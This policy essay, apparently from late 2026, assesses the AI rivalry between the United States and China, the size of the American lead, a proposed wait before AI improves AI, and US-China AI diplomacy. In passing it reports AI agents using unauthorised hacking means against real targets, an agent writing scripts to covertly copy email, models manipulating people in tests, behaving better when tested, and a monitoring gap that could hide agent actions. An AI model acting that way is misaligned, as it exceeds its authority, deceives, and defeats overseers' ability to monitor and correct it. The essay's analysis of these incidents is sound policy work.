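The incidents show that capable agents sometimes use unauthorised means against real targets to complete a task, and that their developers can be slow to notice. They don't show that the agents had lasting ambitions of their own or could have resisted shutdown. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the developers had mostly set the models a hacking exercise and then failed to isolate it from the outside world. That mistake is probably easier to correct than a hidden aim would be.

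The frequency of incidents is hard to interpret too. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, about 8 percent above the earlier peak of 10.5 in March. But companies were using more agents, and people had more reason to report incidents after July, so the figures don't show that any one agent had become more likely to misbehave.

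Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the July attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worries about a more capable group of agents that misbehaves to a similar degree. He wrote in September that in six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The forecast depends on agents becoming more capable and continuing to misbehave about as badly. Measured trends support the growth in capability. There is much less evidence about future misbehaviour, because developers learn from each incident while more capable agents may find new ways to go wrong. Amodei did at least give an end date, September 2027, so readers can check the forecast.

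### Does a lead buy safety?

Many people accept all of this and still think rival states are the greater danger. China has a large army, nuclear weapons and a claim to Taiwan, whereas the AI agents of 2026 did little lasting harm. President Trump has opposed calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

A more careful version of the argument is that a lead can help reduce the other dangers. A company or country that is well ahead can stop to test its systems, but one that is level with its rival would risk falling behind. If the leader falls behind, someone who may care less decides how careful to be. The racing model supports part of this, since in the version where everyone knows everyone's capability, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions.

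There is some evidence that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its companies couldn't follow American work closely. They learn from published methods and from the outputs of American models. If American companies delayed new models to test them, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might not shrink at all. Limits on American computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

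Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He thinks the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this will matter more as AI does more of the research. One objection he considers is that China could pool its chips while the United States couldn't. This is a serious problem, because if four American companies each held a quarter of the American total, each would have only 2.25 times as much computing power as a pooled Chinese project.

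The counter-reply is that a company that is ahead can use its extra months to win customers or start on its next model instead of testing the current one. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's wish to set a safe example while leading the field makes it race towards superintelligence, which draws others into the race. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Thezvi agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

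Outsiders can check how much time a leader gives up. Anthropic's six-week delay is more than symbolic, because it equals about a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead.

It is also far less than Amodei himself thinks useful. He wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of six or seven months would cover about half of one year, and that would use up the whole lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is "nowhere near that long", so he thinks international coordination will probably be necessary. If he is right, no lead that the United States could plausibly build would be enough. If Amodei is right, a lead might nearly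 be enough, provided that China also slowed down when it had less American work to follow. Measuring the lead can't settle the disagreement, which is about how long the safety work will take.

The national lead may also be the wrong one to measure, since a company months ahead of China still has to stay ahead of its American competitors. American companies can use the national lead to take more time for safety work only if they slow down together.

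In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

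That last question is the strongest objection to racing for a decisive lead, because the same power that would make the lead decisive would also make the system hard to control. It is a weaker objection to keeping a modest lead in ordinary military and economic uses, where a rival state is the more familiar danger and probably the more likely one to do serious damage in the next few years. As the systems become more autonomous, the danger they pose grows relative to the danger from a rival state.

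### Could an AI system be the competitor?

Mitre told the Senate that AGI might become "an independent actor on the global stage". An assessor could take this literally and study the AGI as the rival, comparing its resources and habits with those of the people trying to control it.

Some of this is feasible. An AI system's nearest equivalent to a budget is the compute it can use, and the chips sit in data centres that somebody owns. Its habits show up in tests. According to Hindustan Times, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of models trying to manipulate people to get a result, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers are small, but they suggest that models from different companies may have different habits. A tester can also put a model through the same situation a thousand times, whereas Marshall could not run repeated tests on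 the Politburo.

The system's aims are much harder to observe. Developers shape a model with examples and rewards, and nobody can yet reliably read its aims, if it has any, from the billions of numbers inside it. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI had the model, the records of its training and everything the agent wrote, but was still uncertain why the agent had done this. It suspected a side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

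Several different aims can often explain the same behaviour. Russell explains the July break-in by saying that OpenAI asked the agents to do well on an exam, and they went to find the answers. Amodei thinks they acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Both descriptions fit what happened, but they lead to different forecasts. Agents that want a good mark should lose interest once the exam is over, while a devoted collective might not.

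Marshall and Loftus dealt with a similar uncertainty about Soviet aims by studying what Soviet organisations had done over many years. An AI model is seldom in use that long, and the next version may behave differently. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, so good test results are weak evidence of good aims, just as a poor search that found no secret missiles was weak evidence that a rival had none.

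Mirror-imaging is a danger here too. An analyst can credit an AI system with human motives such as pride or a wish for revenge, or assume, at the other extreme, that a computer program can't pursue anything at all. Neither assumption rests on evidence about the system.

An assessor can avoid part of the problem by setting aside a system's aims and comparing what it could do if it tried with what its owners could notice and stop. METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The six days OpenAI took to notice trouble in July are another measurement of this kind. Repeating these measurements at every large laboratory would show whether developers' control is improving as fast as their systems' capabilities. The comparison would be between developers and their systems, with American and Chinese laboratories on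 the same side.

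## Attempts to widen the comparison

Several writers have kept the comparison between the United States and China but tried to add the dangers it leaves out. They disagree about whether those dangers are part of the rivalry or a separate subject.

### Five ways AGI could shift power

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes doesn't predict whether AGI will arrive. He assumes that it exists or soon will, defines it as AI that reaches human levels on a wide variety of tasks, and describes five mechanisms by which it could change the balance between Washington and Beijing:

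- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over the information that people around the world receive;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
- the political effects of all this.

Stokes also divides the competition into four phases, in which both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is close to it, then one has it, and finally both do. He concedes that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or unseen.

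The strongest part of his argument is that having AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance. A state would have to use it for particular valuable jobs and do them more cheaply than by other means, and it would sometimes fail. Marshall made a similar point about counting weapons.

Loss of control doesn't fit the list well because it endangers both countries, whereas growth or new weapons could give one country power at the other's expense. Stokes doesn't mention it in any of his nine recommendations. The closest are talks with allies and China, and a better way of tracking what goes into AGI and when frontier systems pass important thresholds. At least five of the recommendations would help the United States compete with China, and one of those might make a loss of control more likely. He wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, but if it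 stole the system, it would probably not get the people who knew how to control it.

### Five races instead of one

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND argue that the usual picture of a sprint to AGI is dangerously incomplete. They count at least five races with China. Four are to develop the best AI, bring it into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, spread it through the economy, and supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and models. The fifth is a "race to the bottom", in which haste leads to misuse, accidental military escalation or loss of control.

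They give the United States a narrow lead in developing AI and a far more precarious position elsewhere. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and it offers cheap, "good enough" systems to developing countries that American investors neglect. In a podcast interview, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Kahl added that American politicians agree on competing with China but not on the goal. Some hope to contain China until its government collapses. Kahl calls that infeasible and probably reckless, and would settle for an America that stays secure, prosperous and in control of its own affairs. An assessor needs to know which aim the government has, because a trend that helps with one can hinder the other.

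Separating the races avoids the faults of a single index, since a country can lead in one race and trail in another. But Kahl and Mitre sometimes treat China as more unified than the evidence supports. They say its policy of joining civilian and military technology gives it a structural advantage in turning commercial products into weapons, a claim that assumes companies and army units carry out the policy.

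The race to the bottom also differs from the other four in that nobody wants to win it, and speed, which helps in the others, makes it worse. Kahl and Mitre propose rehearsing responses to a catastrophe and cooperating narrowly with China, starting by sharing information about incidents and safe practice. They don't estimate how much speed the United States would have to give up in the other races to appreciably reduce the danger, the figure an official would most want.

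### Looking for ways to limit the rivalry

Some people who work on reducing catastrophic risk would also use net assessment for cooperation. They argue that before looking for a rival's weakness, an analyst should ask whether the two sides could avoid competing in some area, limit the competition, or change its form. Studying the rival's organisations also helps with this, because an analyst who knows which ministry would resist a promise can better judge whether the rival will keep it.

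Cost imposition uses knowledge of a rival to steer it toward choices that put it at a disadvantage, but the same knowledge might help one side encourage the other to behave more safely. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the electronic locks the United States was fitting to its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

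On this view, competitive strategies suit a rival who can't be reconciled and has lasting, predictable weaknesses. The analyst must therefore decide early whether the rival can be reconciled, and the missile gap shows how easily analysts misjudge a rival's intentions. Suspicion is another obstacle, because a study of which Chinese officials favour safety rules would be as useful to a spy as to a diplomat. A government that seeks a limit mainly for its own advantage may also get no agreement.

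### An illustration: a shared wait before AI improves AI

The short assessment below is an illustration, not a finding, and it makes no recommendation. Its question is whether the United States or China would gain from a shared limit on the pace of AI self-improvement.

Dario Amodei proposed the limit on 30 November 2026. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait a fixed time before using it for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic would start with 14.

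During the wait, researchers would use the previous model. If each new model makes research *g* times as fast as the last one did, researchers who wait *w* days lose *w* × (1 − 1/*g*) days of progress in each generation, provided the wait is no longer than the resulting cycle. The cycles in the table are invented.

| Research cycle | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: a new model every 120 days, each making research 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 days (2 percent) | 12 days (10 percent) |
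| Fast: a new model every 30 days, each making research twice as fast | 7 days (23 percent) | 30 days (100 percent) |

The wait hardly affects a company whose models help a little, but greatly slows one whose models are rapidly building their successors. This supports Amodei's claim, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), that even a limited delay prevents the tightest version of the loop. But the loop could still be fast. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens the 14-day offer to braking from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. He imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six waits would add at most 84 days, and only 42 in the fast cycle above.

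The next table makes the two comparisons for a 60-day wait that companies in both countries have promised to keep.

| | United States against China | Both countries against the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst compares | The gap between the best models | How fast AI improves AI, and how fast people can examine each new model |
| Trend | ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind | METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace; no comparable series exists for checking models |
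| Asymmetries | American companies have far more compute; Chinese companies learn from American models; Beijing's published targets concern adoption | AI can speed up research faster than it speeds up human judgment; companies know more than governments |
| Main uncertainty | How much Chinese laboratories already use AI in their own research | Whether 60 days is long enough to find a dangerous flaw |
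| What Washington could verify | Published Chinese models and, roughly, chip supplies, but not which model a Chinese researcher uses | Its own companies' records, if the law required access; the behaviour of Chinese models after release |
| What Beijing could verify | American release dates and outside evaluators' public reports, but not laboratory records | Its own companies' records; American incidents only if Washington or the companies report them |
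| Diagnosis | An equal wait roughly preserves the gap | Both gain time to examine models; nobody has measured how much danger that removes |

The state comparison comes out nearly even. By waiting, the United States would lose some of its chance to pull far ahead, and China would lose some of its chance to catch up suddenly. The US chance is the better one because the United States has more compute. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. If so, Beijing would lose less of what it wants by waiting.

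Waiting alone is riskier. If American companies waited 60 days while Chinese companies kept their previous pace, the United States would lose about a month of its lead each year in the slow cycle. In the fast cycle it would lose six months in the first year, nearly the whole lead. The loss would be smaller if, as ChinaTalk suggests, Chinese companies slowed down too.

Trust therefore matters as much as the gap. Suppose a government values both sides waiting at 4, racing while the other side waits at 3, both racing at 2, and waiting while the other side races at 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side keeps its promise to wait, waiting is better when 4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above two-thirds. Inspectors could raise *p*. But if the government values racing alone at 5, it will race however much it trusts the other side. Which case applies depends on the government's view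 of the hazard, because winning a race alone is worth little to a government that expects to lose control of the result.

The two-part assessment is therefore more useful than either half, because an official needs the hazard comparison to see much reason for a limit and the state comparison to see why a promise might fail. The entries on verification are the weakest, because the only proof of a breach would be in a laboratory's own records.

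### When Cold War rivals studied a common danger

In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to work out how their governments could detect nuclear tests. They agreed on a network of about 170 land stations, which they thought could detect most explosions down to about five kilotons. This was perhaps the closest the two sides came to a joint assessment. Within months, data from new American underground tests suggested that small explosions were harder to detect than the scientists had thought, and the two sides began arguing about detection again.

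Both sides stopped testing that autumn, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could largely detect for itself. It left out underground tests because the two governments couldn't agree on inspections. Each side carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, but put far less radioactive fallout into the air. A waiting period for AI might likewise reduce a shared hazard without ending the competition.

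The United States and the Soviet Union also took steps to prevent accidental war. They set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of any unidentified objects their missile warning systems detected that could create a risk of nuclear war.

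The parallel with AI is weak. A nuclear test in the atmosphere left debris that aircraft could collect thousands of miles away, but using the wrong model in a laboratory leaves no trace outside it. The two governments also owned their weapons, while companies own most frontier models and a government can only regulate what it knows about. The Geneva talks of 1958 led to a treaty five years later, and if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would double 15 times in that period. By 1963, leaders on both sides had seen what nuclear weapons did to cities and had just come close to using them. AI incidents so far have done little lasting damage, which gives leaders less reason to accept a burdensome limit.

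### Diplomacy in December 2026

President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for more talks. The first dialogue took place in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes it as part of the regular trade negotiations, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it.

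On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese State Council calling them an "AI Dialogue". Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability. The channel still needs an agreed list of what counts as an incident, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The 1971 agreement was more definite about what counted as an incident.

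Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, says the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but didn't mention military systems. The promise extends one Xi and President Biden made in November 2024 to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds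 that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. UDN gives 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue.

None of this limits how fast AI advances. At home, Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September, which the Associated Press described as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good", and he has opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it.

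The calls for limits have come mainly from the companies. Amodei now wants a federal law that would make companies assess the risks before each new training run, submit to tests by the government or licensed organisations, and give independent experts the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The regulator could block the release of a model it found too dangerous. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before it crosses each threshold, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. The wait Amodei proposes is easier to check, because an assessor inside a company can look up a date, while there is no agreed scale for how far a system exceeds human intelligence.

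Within days, prominent Chinese advisers rejected the calls to slow down. DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* covers a forum in Hong Kong where Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development matters most. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation and suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University agreed with the Americans that AI has already begun to improve itself. The speakers favoured working with the United States on safety risks.

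The common ground in December 2026 therefore seems to be testing and incident reports. Neither government supports a limit on pace, so the shared wait in the illustration remains hypothetical. Washington issued its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

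### The cost of a wider frame

Marshall's assessments were useful partly because they left so much out. Analysts studying one balance could ask a definite question, gather years of data and reach a judgment that a secretary of defense would remember. An analyst working with five mechanisms, four phases and five races can mention everything without concluding much. A small staff that studies accidents, terrorists, jobs and propaganda as well as China's armed forces will know less about each.

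A broad assessment is also easier to misuse. An official who wants to tighten chip controls can quote the findings on China, and one who wants a treaty can quote the findings on accidents. Combining both in one score would bring back the problem of choosing the weights. Other organisations may also be better at studying the hazard, since engineers who test models know more about how models fail than specialists on the Chinese army do.

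These are good reasons to keep the comparisons separate and narrow, but not to drop the second one. Marshall's office concentrated on rivals and said little publicly about the long wars that drained American strength, so a narrow focus has also led to omissions. An analyst can decide case by case whether to include the hazard by asking whether it could change the diagnosis. It does for a limit on self-improvement, but it probably doesn't for a comparison of how many interceptors each side can fire in the first week of a war, so the analyst can leave it out there.
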